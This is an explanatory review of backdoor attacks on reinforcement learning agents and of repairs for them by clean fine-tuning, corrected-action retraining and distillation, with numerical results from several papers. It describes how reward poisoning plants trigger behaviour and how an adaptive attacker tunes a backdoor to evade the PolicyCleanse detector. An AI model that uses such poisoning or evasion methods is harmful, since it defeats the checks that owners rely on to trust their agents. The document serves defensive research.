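# Repairing trojaned reinforcement learning policies by retraining, unlearning and pruning

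## What a trojaned policy is and what a repair must restore

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a state (or a partial observation of it), chooses an action, and collects a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy maps observations to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. A trojaned policy contains a second behaviour hidden by an attacker. The agent performs normally until it encounters a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, and then takes actions that make it fail at its task. "Trojan" and "backdoor" mean the same thing in this literature. Repair begins once somebody has found a trigger, or has good reason to suspect a policy, and wants to make the agent work properly again.

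In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An agent playing it has a short stack of recent screen images as its state, can take four actions, and earns a reward for breaking a brick. Its return is the total reward over an episode, here one game, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

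Many algorithms train a second network, the value function, alongside the policy to estimate the expected return from a given state. An action's advantage is the expected return from taking that action minus the average expected return from the state. The attacker exploits the training step, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

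### How a false reward plants the backdoor

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) put a backdoor into a Breakout agent, triggered by a patch of three by three pixels in the top left corner of the screen. Their attacker sits between the game and the agent during training and stamps the patch on as few as 20,000 of 80 million screens. On half of the stamped screens, the attacker replaces the agent's choice with a target action and gives a reward of +1, and on the other half it substitutes some other action and gives −1.

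The −1 rewards matter as much as the +1 rewards. Suppose the target action is "move left", and ignore everything that happens after the stamped screen. The rewards average zero, so moving left has an advantage of +1, every other action has an advantage of −1, and training pushes hard towards moving left. If the attacker gave +1 for every action, the average would be +1 and moving left would have no advantage. In the untargeted version of the attack, the attacker does this by picking a random action on each stamped screen and always rewarding it with +1, which produces an agent that moves more or less at random when the patch appears.

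The value network trains on the same rewards as the policy, so the attacker corrupts both. It learns to predict a high return for a bad move on a screen stamped with the trigger, although the real game gives no reward for that move. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a method for detecting and removing backdoors, bases its search for triggers on these inflated predictions. The paper calls the false reward "ultra-high", which is a little misleading for TrojDRL. There the attacker keeps the reward within the normal range of −1 to +1, since it only has to be high for a move that deserves nothing.

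Without the patch, the trojaned Breakout agents survived about as long as an ordinary one. Kiourti and colleagues then kept the patch on the screen from a random moment in the game onward. The agent with the targeted backdoor lost a life after 24 screens on average, against 723 for an ordinary agent under the same treatment. The ball returns to the paddle roughly every 20-odd screens, so the trojaned agent tends to miss the next ball. They also tried a weaker attacker who can tamper with the game's screens and rewards but cannot overwrite actions, and so must wait for the agent to pick the target action by itself. The agent trained under this attack lasted 26 screens, so the attacker does not need to control the agent's moves during training.

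### Opponents, teams and datasets

A patch trigger requires an attacker who can alter what appears on the agent's screen. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. The victims are simulated ants and humanoids in two-player contests such as sumo or a race to a finish line, and the opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a number of steps.

Wang and colleagues implant this backdoor in two stages. They first train an agent to lose quickly, by reversing the sign of the game's reward and adding a fixed penalty for every step. It has to lose fast because the victim must remember the trigger after the opponent returns to normal play, and its memory fades. They then script a player that follows a winning policy until the opponent shows the trigger and the losing policy afterwards, and record its games. The victim learns to copy the recorded actions by supervised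 learning (behaviour cloning). The recordings omit the script's flag for whether the trigger has occurred, so the victim has to infer this from its observations. The victim is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

BackdooRL uses its reversed reward only to train the teacher, so the victim never receives a false reward for failing. The victim learns by behaviour cloning, which needs no value function, so the account of a poisoned value network fits BackdooRL less directly than it fits TrojDRL. The damage is still large. In the humanoid race, the victim won 47.1% of its games against a normal opponent, almost the same as a clean agent's 47.4%, but only 9.9% after the trigger. Its defeats also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of the triggered games ended in a tie, so the defeat rate alone is a misleading measure of the backdoor's effect.

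Marnet (Yanjiao Chen, Zhicong Zheng and Xueluan Gong, 2022) applies the patch to teams of agents that share a goal. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trigger module, a module that poisons actions and a module that falsifies rewards, which is close to the TrojDRL recipe. The harm spreads differently, because one agent that abandons its role can make its teammates perform worse even when their own networks are sound. When Chen and colleagues reproduced the attack on SMAC, a set of StarCraft battles for cooperating agents, the patch cut one kind of team's winning rate from 74.4% to 6.5% and another's from 93.0% to 1.3%. *BLAST* (2025) exploits the same weakness with a single backdoored agent, whose false reward rises as its clean teammates get closer to situations in which the team is known to fail.

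In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without acting in the environment, so whoever publishes the recordings can plant a backdoor without touching the training run. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) altered 10% of the data for four driving and robot-control tasks, pairing a trigger with a bad action and a high reward. Agents trained on this data lost between 47% and 65% of their performance when the trigger appeared for 20 steps. The attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) needs even less access. The attacker supplies another agent for the victim to train with, and that agent's legitimate moves cause the bad action to be rewarded, so a defender who looks for altered rewards would find none.

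### The shortcut hypothesis

Repairs that target particular neurons assume that the backdoor sits in a few of them. Chen and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on neural networks, which holds that implanting a backdoor creates one or a few shortcuts, paths through a small number of neurons that connect the trigger to the bad action and activate when the trigger appears. If that is right, a repairer can disable the backdoor by changing a handful of neurons and leave the rest of the agent's skill alone. If the behaviour is spread across the whole network, the repairer has to retrain broadly.

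The evidence for this hypothesis is suggestive. A defender usually has to work with a restored trigger, which is often an inexact reconstruction of the attacker's. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a restored trigger that causes the same bad actions as the original should activate some of the same neurons. They compared the most active neurons under each trigger and found a large overlap. This makes a common pathway plausible, but it doesn't establish that the pathway belongs to the backdoor alone, because a neuron that fires strongly on a screen with the trigger may fire just as strongly on one without it.

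An earlier result may point the other way. Kiourti and colleagues clustered the last-layer activations behind their Breakout agent's target action into two groups, hoping to separate the screens stamped with the trigger from the clean ones. The stamped screens fell inside one of the clean groups. They separated only when the activations were clustered into three groups, and the researchers chose three only because they already knew which screens carried the trigger. In the last layer, then, the trace of the trigger was no more conspicuous than the ordinary differences between clean screens. A shortcut could still exist in earlier layers, or in single neurons that a clustering algorithm would miss.

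### What the repairer has to work with

A repairer needs at least the policy's weights, since a repair changes them. Chen and colleagues also assume access to the value network, a clean copy of the environment, and enough computing power to test and fine-tune a policy but not to train one from scratch. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) defend against triggers made of an opponent's moves. They don't use the value network, but they can run the suspect agent in its game and observe its rewards. Another repairer may have a log of episodes in which the deployed agent failed, some of which may show the trigger. The owner of an offline agent may still have the training data.

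For a small agent, training a new policy may well be the best cure. Kiourti and colleagues used a machine with four consumer graphics cards that finished an Atari training run about every 2.4 hours. The argument for repair gets stronger as the agent becomes more expensive to train or the owner has fewer resources. People outsource training because they lack the hardware or the environment, and they still lack it when they discover the backdoor. If the attacker planted the backdoor through the environment or the dataset, training a new policy on the same material plants it again.

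### Clean cost and recovery

Wang and colleagues write the policy they want to implant as two policies joined by a condition:

π(s) = π_fail(s) if triggered, π_win(s) otherwise.

A successful repair leaves the agent playing like π_win with or without the trigger. An evaluation therefore has to measure both how much performance the repair restores when the trigger is present and how much it loses when the trigger is absent.

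Clean return is the policy's return when no trigger appears. Triggered return is the same measure when the attacker's trigger does appear. Where a game reports scores or winning rates, those stand in for the return. Two ratios follow:

- Clean cost = (clean return before repair − clean return after) ÷ clean return before.
- Recovery = (triggered return after repair − triggered return before) ÷ (clean return before − triggered return before).

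In an invented example, a trojaned Breakout agent scores 300 on clean screens and 20 when the patch appears. After the repair, it scores 285 and 230. The drop in clean score is (300 − 285) ÷ 300, or 5%, and the recovery is (230 − 20) ÷ (300 − 20), or 75%. A negative drop means that the agent plays better on clean screens than before, which sometimes happens when the repair also acts as extra training. A recovery near zero means that the backdoor still works.

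The ratios have limits that matter when comparing methods. Triggered return depends on how often the trigger appears. Chen and colleagues measure it with the trigger on every state, while Gong and colleagues put the trigger on about 5% of the steps, and the same policy could score much lower under the first schedule than under the second. Clean cost depends on the zero point of a game's scores. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a fall from 20 to 18 gives a clean cost of 10%. If the same scores were counted from 0 to 42, the clean cost would be about 5%. Recovery does not depend on the zero point, because it uses only differences between scores.

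Both ratios are measured against the trojaned policy's own clean return, which may be lower than a clean agent's. In the sumo game of Wang and colleagues, an agent without a backdoor won 35.5% of its games and the victim won 28.1% when the trigger was absent, so a recovery of 100% would bring the victim back only to 28.1%.

### Repair and run-time filtering

Published repairs change a policy's weights by fine-tuning, unlearning, neuron re-initialisation or pruning. Fine-tuning continues training the network from its current weights. Unlearning removes a chosen behaviour, or the influence of chosen data, from the network, often through fine-tuning. Neuron re-initialisation resets the weights of selected neurons, which can then train again. Pruning permanently removes neurons or fixes their output at zero.

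Other defences leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the agent runs, in some cases by cleaning the input. Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022 to project each observation onto a "safe" subspace to remove the trigger before the policy receives it. When Chen and colleagues tried this on trojaned Breakout agents, the average score rose from 8 to 140 with the trigger patch on every screen, but fell from 298 to 142 on clean screens. They suspect that the projection distorts clean screens.

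Yu and colleagues filter the policy's output instead. At each step, their method compares the policy's action probabilities with statistics from clean runs. When the deviation stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, the method has a set probability of replacing the agent's action with one typical of clean play at that point. They designed it for a defender who has downloaded a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. Avoiding retraining is an advantage over most repairs, but the backdoor stays in the weights, so any copy run without the filter is still trojaned.

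## Fine-tuning without knowing the trigger

The simplest repair is to keep training the suspect policy in a clean environment with the true rewards. The owner doesn't have to find or reconstruct the trigger, and the agent may even get better at its task. But ordinary play contains no trigger, so the extra training may never change the weights behind the backdoor, and for a very simple policy one can prove that it never does.

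### The zero-gradient argument

A linear policy gives each action a score,

z_a = Σ_i W_ai · x_i + b_a,

where x_i is the i-th feature of the state, W_ai is the weight connecting that feature to action a, and b_a is a constant. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so that the odds between two actions are e raised to the difference between their scores. Policy-gradient training changes each weight in proportion to the advantage of the action the agent took, multiplied by

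∂ log π(a′ | x) / ∂W_ak = (1[a = a′] − π(a | x)) · x_k.

Here a′ is the action taken, and 1[a = a′] equals 1 when a is that action and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the value of feature k. Suppose feature k is the trigger, equal to 1 on triggered states and 0 on clean ones. The expression is then zero on every clean state, whatever the agent does and whatever reward it gets, so fine-tuning on clean states does not change the weight the attacker set, however long it runs. Behaviour cloning with discrete actions uses the same expression without the advantage, so the result holds there too.

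In an invented example, the good action leads the bad one by 2 points on a typical clean state, which makes it about 7 times as likely. The trigger adds 5 points to the bad action, which puts it 3 points ahead and makes it about 20 times as likely as the good one. Fine-tuning then widens the clean lead from 2 points to 3, so the trigger puts the bad action only 2 points ahead, or about 7 times as likely. The agent resists the trigger a little better, but the attacker's weight hasn't changed and the trigger still adds 5 points. A small rise in triggered return after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has removed any of the trojan.

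The argument holds even if the feature isn't zero. If a pixel has the same grey value on every clean screen, its weight changes only in step with the constant b_a, and the policy never learns how to respond when the pixel changes colour. Training on clean screens also leaves the value network's inflated predictions in place, because only the real return from triggered states would correct them.

The argument is weaker for deep networks because they share weights. In the first layer, the gradient on a weight still contains the input feature as a factor, so the weights leading out of an always-zero input stay fixed. In later layers, a neuron that carries the trigger's signal may also help with clean play, and clean training then changes its outgoing weights. Atari networks usually begin with convolutional filters, small sets of weights that slide over the whole screen, so a filter that responds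 to the trigger patch also processes the ball and the paddle. Clean training can therefore erode the backdoor as a side effect. But the clean objective is the same for networks with and without the backdoor if they play clean states identically, so nothing pushes training towards removing it.

Some ReLU neurons have negative input on every clean state, so they output zero and neither their incoming nor their outgoing weights receive a gradient. Clean training leaves a backdoor that runs through such neurons as intact as the one in the linear policy. Clean training also corrects little in a policy that already plays well, because the factor 1 − π(a′ | x) is close to zero when the agent is nearly certain of its action.

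Weight decay can change the outcome by shrinking every weight slightly at each update, W ← (1 − ηλ)W, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The gradient restores the weights that clean play needs but not the weight on the trigger feature, which halves every ln 2 ÷ (ηλ) updates. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.01 that takes about 231,000 updates, possibly more than the owner can run. The trigger weight can shrink much faster with Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the owner adds the decay as a penalty in the loss, Adam turns the tiny pull on the trigger weight into steps of nearly the full learning rate, and a weight of 1 could disappear within a few thousand updates. Decay is not guaranteed to remove the trojan from a deep network, because the trigger signal may run through weights that clean play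 keeps restoring.

### One attack, two different results

Wang and colleagues tried clean fine-tuning on their own victim agents, whose trigger is an opponent standing still. They generated 1,000 normal episodes and trained each victim on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The victims had needed about 150 epochs to learn the backdoor. Each agent then played 1,000 games against an opponent that showed the trigger. The last column of the table gives the recovery calculated from the agents' winning rates.

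| Game | Triggered, before | Triggered, after | No trigger, before | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 58% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% | −13% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% | 21% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works only in an extremely limited sense, which seems a little harsh for two of the four games, where it recovered more than half of the lost winning rate. But the ants' winning rate was still about 11 percentage points lower than without the trigger, and the humanoid runner got worse, which they attribute to overfitting. Each rate comes from 1,000 games, so luck accounts for a point or two, and the runner's decline is probably real. They report winning rates after the repair only with the trigger present, so any loss in performance without it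 is unknown.

Another 500 epochs changed the winning rates by no more than about 1%, whereas a backdoor that was slowly wearing off should have kept weakening. Wang and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning strengthens the winning policy but can't make the agent forget the failing one, because the trigger seldom occurs in normal play. This is close to the zero-gradient argument. In the invented example above, too, the triggered result improves only while the clean lead grows. Guo and colleagues later used this fine-tuning as the baseline for their own repair, which they say beats it by at least 3% in winning rate.

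Chen and colleagues also used clean fine-tuning as a baseline, on a wider set of attacks. They fine-tuned five trojaned policies for each of nine scenarios and measured each policy over 1,000 rounds. In the poisoned environment, every state carried the attacker's own trigger. Four scenarios are Atari games with a trigger patch, for which the results are scores. The other five are two StarCraft teams, one trained with QMIX and one with COMA, and the three two-player games of Wang and colleagues, for which the results are winning rates.

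| Scenario | Clean, before → after | Triggered, before → after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 317 | 8.0 → 10.6 | 0.9% |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 614 | 19 → 21 | 0.3% |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 13,151 | 150 → 173 | 0.2% |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 1,785 | 146 → 159 | 0.8% |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% → 73.6% | 6.5% → 6.7% | 0.3% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% → 90.5% | 1.3% → 5.3% | 4.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% → 53.5% | 16.5% → 18.4% | 5.2% |
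| Sumo | 28.9% → 30.1% | 11.2% → 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% → 50.6% | 22.5% → 21.5% | −3.7% |

Fine-tuning did little harm to clean performance, with losses between −6% and 3%, but it left the backdoor almost intact. The gain of 2.6 points in Breakout is smaller than the spread of 4.8 between the five policies before the repair. The COMA teams may be an exception. Their triggered winning rate after fine-tuning has a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Since a winning rate can't be negative, one or two of the five backdoors probably weakened noticeably while the others did not.

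Recovery in the last three rows is much lower than in the earlier test, although the attack is the same and the triggered winning rates before repair differ by less than two points. In You Shall Not Pass, sumo and the ant race, recovery was 21%, 67% and 58% for Wang and colleagues, compared with 5%, 7% and −4% here. The difference must come largely from the fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of recorded games, apparently by the same supervised copying that had produced the victims. Chen and colleagues describe their baseline as direct fine-tuning in the clean environment, and their main text gives neither its length nor its learning rate. Copying recorded moves corrects the agent wherever its move differs from the recording, even if the difference hardly affects the result, whereas reinforcement learning only weakly corrects an agent that already plays well. This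 might explain the gap, but nobody has run the two procedures side by side on the same victims.

### Offline agents retrained on clean data

The repairer of an offline agent works with a fixed dataset. Gong and colleagues used the clean experiences they had replaced when poisoning each dataset, which the agents had never seen. They fine-tuned agents trained with nine offline algorithms on these experiences for 50,000 epochs, a tenth of the original training, and left the other settings unchanged. The tasks were controlling three simulated robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D) and driving a car in a lane (Carla-Lane).

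To test the backdoors, they showed the trigger for one step in every 20. Before the repair, this cut the average return by 39.2% in Hopper, 23.4% in Half-Cheetah, 29.9% in Walker2D and 17.2% in Carla-Lane. Fine-tuning changed the triggered returns by +3.4%, +8.1%, −0.9% and +1.2% respectively. Applying these changes to the average returns across the nine algorithms gives a recovery of roughly 5% of the lost return in Hopper, 26% in Half-Cheetah, slightly less than zero in Walker2D and 4% in Carla-Lane. The conversion is rough, since an average of nine percentage changes is not the percentage change of the average. Even so, the Half-Cheetah agents seem to have regained about a quarter of the return they lost to the trigger, which is more than the phrase "only 8.1%" suggests.

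Full recovery is probably not possible in these tasks. When Gong and colleagues showed the same triggers to agents without a backdoor, returns fell by 3.3% on average, compared with 27.4% for the poisoned agents. The triggers therefore do some of their damage by disturbing the agent's sensors, and removing the backdoor wouldn't undo that part.

The robots' trigger is a changed velocity reading for one part of the body. That input varies in clean data, so its weights do receive gradients and the linear argument doesn't strictly apply. Most of the backdoor still survived, probably because the clean set came from the same source as the agents' training data, so they already fitted it well and the updates were small. The clean data also contained no triggered states, so it had no true rewards for those states to correct the false ones.

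### Longer training and a more violent schedule

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present an attack that adjusts its false reward automatically during the victim's training. Each trigger makes the agent take one particular target action. They tested defences on two small control problems. In Acrobot, the agent chooses among three torques to swing the free end of a two-part chain above a certain height. In Pendulum, it chooses from a continuous range of torques to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They fine-tuned the Acrobot victim for another 1 million steps and the Pendulum victim for another 5 million, with the original training settings.

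Attack success is the share of triggered steps on which the agent takes the target action (or, in Pendulum, an action within 0.05 of it). Fine-tuning lowered attack success gradually but not to zero, and the agents' performance on the normal task hardly changed. The paper shows the decline only as curves, without values, so it is hard to say how much of the backdoor was left or whether a few million more steps would have removed the rest.

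Sha and colleagues proposed super-fine-tuning in 2022 as a way to remove backdoors from deep networks. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate by large amounts. The high phases are meant to remove the backdoor, and the low phases to restore normal performance. According to Ma and colleagues, it works better than plain fine-tuning in ordinary deep learning, but in their two control tasks, performance on the normal task dropped sharply and never recovered.

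The paper's two accounts of what happened to the backdoor don't quite agree. According to the discussion section, attack success fell faster than under fine-tuning. According to the appendix, the agent forgot faster but the reduction was less pronounced. Both could be true if attack success dropped quickly at first and then levelled off above the fine-tuning curve, but the paper doesn't give the numbers needed to check this. On either account, the owner ends up with a ruined agent that still has part of its backdoor.

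Ma and colleagues attribute the harm from super-fine-tuning to the instability of deep reinforcement learning, where performance swings more often and more sharply during training. A plausible reason is that the agent collects its own data. A classifier's training images stay the same when the learning rate changes, so training at a low rate can repair damage done at a high rate, whereas an agent that gets worse at Acrobot plays worse games and then has to learn from them. If this is right, super-fine-tuning might do less harm to an offline agent, which learns from a fixed dataset, but Gong and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning.

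### Why the results differ

The type of trigger probably explains some of the variation. Ma and colleagues' triggers overwrite one number in the state with an extreme value. Several of their Acrobot triggers set the sine or cosine of a joint angle to 1, which also happens in clean play whenever the joint passes through that angle. The chain even starts each game hanging almost straight down, with the cosines close to 1. Clean play therefore keeps updating the weights on such inputs and teaches the right action in states that look partly triggered. It provides no such training when the trigger is a patch that never appears on a clean Atari screen. An opponent standing still is somewhere in between, since players do sometimes pause. However, Chen and colleagues found almost no recovery in the standing-still games too, which doesn't fit this pattern neatly.

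Training lengths are hard to compare because the tests measure them variously in passes through 1,000 games, epochs of offline training, and steps in the environment. Wang and colleagues found that more training made no difference after the first 200 epochs. Ma and colleagues found a gradual decline, which makes it more likely that length mattered there. Gong and colleagues report returns at only one endpoint, which isn't enough to distinguish a slow decline from a plateau.

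The tests also provide little evidence about the effect of the learning rate. Gong and colleagues and Ma and colleagues kept the original training settings except in the super-fine-tuning runs, where swings in the learning rate ruined the agents. A steady rate a few times higher than normal might weaken the backdoor without destroying the policy, but none of the four papers reports trying one.

Network size may matter as well. Ma and colleagues' policies in Acrobot and Pendulum have hidden layers of just 64 units, a few thousand weights in all, while an Atari network typically has hundreds of thousands or more. In a small network the clean skill and the backdoor have to share many neurons, so clean training is more likely to disturb the backdoor. These policies also use the tanh function, whose output is almost never exactly zero, so they have few of the silent neurons that protect a backdoor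 from clean training. However, networks tend to lose plasticity, the capacity to learn new things, as training goes on, and this would presumably slow down repair. Ma and colleagues found that attack success was 10.5% lower when they planted a single backdoor in a finished policy instead of a new one, and they attribute this to lost plasticity. None of the four tests varied network size alone, so its effect is still a guess.

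Some of the disagreement may come from the use of different measures. Attack success is measured per step, while scores and winning rates depend on whole games. A Breakout agent that makes the wrong move on 60% of triggered screens instead of 100% would probably still miss the ball and score close to zero. The gradual decline in attack success that Ma and colleagues observed could therefore have happened in Chen and colleagues' Atari agents without showing up in their scores.

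These researchers all had the attacker's trigger, so they could measure how much of the backdoor remained after fine-tuning. An owner without the trigger sees only the clean return, which in Breakout rose from 298 to 317 while the backdoor still worked. None of these backdoors was designed to survive retraining, though other attackers have since tried to build ones that do. The owner needs a trigger to check the repair, and an owner who has one can also train the agent on the states where it appears.

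## How PolicyCleanse retrains a policy on corrected actions

To train an agent on states where the trigger appears, the owner needs to know the right action in each one. The suspect agent's own actions can't be used because it plays to lose in those states. PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues' defence for two-player games, finds the right actions by trial and error in the simulator and then trains the agent to copy them.

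The repair starts from pseudo triggers, which are sequences of opponent moves that make the agent collapse, whether or not they match the attacker's sequence. Guo and colleagues find them by training an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's.

### Correcting one step at a time

The defender plays the pseudo triggers against the agent and records the games in which it fails, as a list of states and actions s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. For each step n, the defender returns the simulator to the recorded state s_n and looks for the action with the highest discounted return from there:

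â_n = argmax Σ_{t ≥ n} γ^t · R(s_t, a_t), starting from the recorded s_n.

R is the agent's true reward in the game and γ is the discount factor. The states after s_n come from the simulator and depend on the agent's new actions. The value of an action at step n depends on how the agent plays afterwards, so the search must also improve the later actions, which Guo and colleagues do with a policy gradient. They keep only the first action, replace a_n in the record with it, and move on to the next recorded state.

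A defender who has a benign agent for the same game can skip the search and use the action that agent would take in s_n. That defender could often just use the benign agent instead, so the search is the more interesting case.

This invented example uses the discount factor (0.995) and the rewards for winning and losing (1,000 and −1,000) that Guo and colleagues use. A humanoid in a race has just seen a pseudo trigger at step 30. The comparison below covers three possible actions and ignores the small rewards along the way.

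| Action at step 30 | What follows | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Bend forward (recorded) | Falls and loses 10 steps later | −1,000 × 0.995^10 = −951 |
| Slow down | Stays upright, loses 100 steps later | −1,000 × 0.995^100 = −606 |
| Keep running | Wins 100 steps later | 1,000 × 0.995^100 = 606 |

The formula discounts from the start of the game, so it multiplies all three returns by another 0.995^30, or about 0.86, which leaves their order unchanged. "Keep running" replaces "bend forward" as the action to copy in this state. If no action could win, the search would pick one that loses after 100 steps over one that loses after 10, so the agent learns to stay on its feet for as long as it can when it can't win. A real humanoid action is a list of 17 numbers, so the search adjusts them gradually instead of comparing a few fixed options.

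Corrected states produce a gradient on the trigger's weights, which clean play never does. In the linear policy discussed earlier, the trigger puts the bad action 3 points ahead, giving it a probability of about 95%. The trigger feature is 1 in a corrected state, so an update that trains the policy to copy the good action lowers the trigger's weight for the bad action by 0.95 times the learning rate and raises its weight for the good action by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update cuts the trigger's push toward the bad action from 5 points to about 4.8.

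### Why ordinary games stay in the mix

The last step is behaviour cloning on a mixture of corrected games and ordinary games that the agent has played against itself. The linear policy shows why the ordinary games are needed. Each action's constant b_a gets exactly the same update as its trigger weight, because both are multiplied by 1 in every triggered state. If the policy were trained on corrected games alone, it would therefore learn to prefer the corrected action in every state as much as it learned to ignore the trigger, and it would play worse in any clean state where the other action is right. Training on ordinary games moves the constants back, so the trigger weights make the correction instead.

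The ordinary games are recorded from the suspect agent itself, so training it to copy them has an expected gradient of zero at the start. They only affect training once the corrected games have changed the weights, and then they hold the agent at its existing level of clean play, including any weakness the attacker introduced. The sumo victim agents of Wang and colleagues played worse than a clean agent even without the trigger, and copying self-play wouldn't close that gap.

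### The test on BackdooRL agents

Guo and colleagues implanted the backdoors with BackdooRL, Wang and colleagues' attack, in four games in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the ant race, the humanoid race, You Shall Not Pass and humanoid sumo. They left out ant sumo because the trojaned ants mostly stood still. Each victim was an LSTM with two layers of 128 units and had its own random trigger, by default 25 moves long.

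For the repair, PolicyCleanse collected 10,000 ordinary games for the ant race and 100,000 for each of the other environments, then trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. This took close to two hours per agent with parallel computation, plus roughly two and a half hours to find a first pseudo trigger. PolicyCleanse describes this time as acceptable compared with the millions of iterations needed to train such an agent from scratch.

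Guo and colleagues gave the same number of samples to Wang and colleagues' clean fine-tuning and report that their repair's winning rate was at least 3% higher in all four games. They show the winning rates of the trojaned agent, the two repaired agents and a benign agent only in a bar chart without printed values, and they don't say whether the 3% is in percentage points or relative to the fine-tuned agent's winning rate. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned ants won 39.0% of their triggered games, so the smallest improvement would take a similar agent to 42.0% if the 3% is in percentage points, or 40.2% if it is relative. Both are well below the 49.9% those ants won without the trigger.

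Guo and colleagues say both repairs improved the agents significantly in the ant race and You Shall Not Pass, but they don't claim this for fine-tuning in the humanoid race or sumo. This is consistent with the original test for the humanoid race but not for sumo, where fine-tuning had worked best. They report no winning rate for repaired agents against an ordinary opponent, so we don't know how the repairs affect play against one.

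Guo and colleagues also varied the number of pseudo triggers up to 3,000, using one randomly chosen trojaned agent per game and averaging over ten runs. In the three humanoid games, 1,500 were enough for the best result. In the ant race, performance fell once the number passed about 1,000. They report these results, too, only as a plot, and they do not explain the difference between the games.

The mixing ratio may be responsible. If each pseudo trigger contributes one corrected game, 1,000 triggers give one corrected game for every ten ordinary ones in the ant race. In the humanoid games, where the ordinary set is ten times larger, even 3,000 would give only three for every hundred. The ants may have had too few ordinary games to preserve their running skill. The plotted winning rate is against an opponent that shows the trigger, but an ant still has to run a normal race to beat it, so a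 loss of ordinary skill would lower this rate too. Repeating the ant experiment with 100,000 ordinary games would test this explanation.

Another possible explanation is the quality of the ants' pseudo triggers. When Guo and colleagues plotted the moves in two dimensions, the humanoids' pseudo triggers lay close to the attacker's real trigger. In the ant race, the real trigger lay on the boundary between ordinary moves and pseudo triggers, so extra pseudo triggers may have trained the agent against moves that no attacker uses.

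### What copying cannot teach

A cloned agent can be no better than its labels, and PolicyCleanse finds each label with a small search. In the humanoid games, the trigger search takes actions for 10 steps and then observes the agent for another 50. If the corrected games are equally long, 1,500 of them contain 90,000 steps to relabel. Relabeling them all in two hours would require more than 12 searches per second, without counting the time for cloning. Guo and colleagues don't report how many simulated steps each search uses, so it is hard to say how close the labels come to the best action.

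The corrected games also contain few of the states that a repaired agent will encounter. The record pairs each corrected action with a state that the failing agent reached, and the next state still follows from the old, bad action. The data therefore covers what a humanoid should do at each moment of a fall. Ideally, a repaired humanoid would not start to fall and would spend the rest of the game upright with the trigger in its memory. Neither the corrected games nor the ordinary ones contain much of that combination, so the agent has to generalise from both.

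*TMT* (2026), a paper on robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, avoids this mismatch. Its repair keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored policy as a teacher and shows it only the clean view of a scene. The teacher's actions drive two versions of the scene, one with the trigger and one without, and a student learns to produce the teacher's action from either view by minimising

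‖π_student(o) − π_teacher(o)‖² + ‖π_student(õ) − π_teacher(o)‖²,

where o is the clean observation and õ the triggered one. The student therefore sees triggered observations along the path of a robot that is doing its job. Across three attacks, success on the original task with the trigger present rose to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and success without it changed by at most 2.2%.

Taking the correct label from the same state without the trigger is simpler and apparently very effective, but it requires a clean version of every triggered state. A clean version exists when the trigger is a white patch or a red dot on a camera image. An opponent's moves change the positions and speeds of the bodies in the game, so a clean version may not exist, and the defender has to search for the right action or get it from a benign agent.

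Copying also can't correct failures that the defender never found. In sumo, Guo and colleagues noticed that the trojaned humanoids often fell when an opponent made any move that differed from ordinary play, even if the opponent was untrained. They suspect that these agents had overfitted to normal opponents. This sensitivity makes pseudo triggers easy to find but leaves a much wider range of moves to correct. In *PolicyGuard*, a later paper with the same first author, Guo and Huang (2026) report that PolicyCleanse scored near 0.5 at separating triggered from normal behaviour in an attack setting they call "hard-coded", which is no better than guessing. Without usable pseudo triggers, PolicyCleanse has no failed games to correct.

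### An attacker who knows the defence

Guo and colleagues list sensitivity to adaptive attacks as a limitation of PolicyCleanse, and they built such an attack. PolicyCleanse finds triggers by looking for a sharp fall in the agent's reward, so a backdoor that makes the agent fail slowly can evade it. The attacker sets a performance target for the failing policy, implants the backdoor, and runs PolicyCleanse on the result. If the search finds a pseudo trigger within 5,000 iterations, the attacker makes the failure milder; otherwise, the attacker makes it more severe. Each round halves the range of possible targets, which starts at −1,000 to 1,000, and the process usually took 10 to 13 rounds.

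The resulting agents escaped detection in all four games, but the attack became at least 19.6% less effective and the agents took 14% to 59% more steps to fail. In the ant race, You Shall Not Pass and sumo, the triggered agent failed hardly more often than a benign one. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers would have little incentive to evade their defence this way, though they allow that a better attack might keep its strength. Their argument is persuasive for those three games. They don't make the same claim for the humanoid race, where the owner may have a working backdoor and no pseudo triggers to start a repair from. They tested no attack designed to survive the retraining.

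### Plan2Cleanse and the case against retraining

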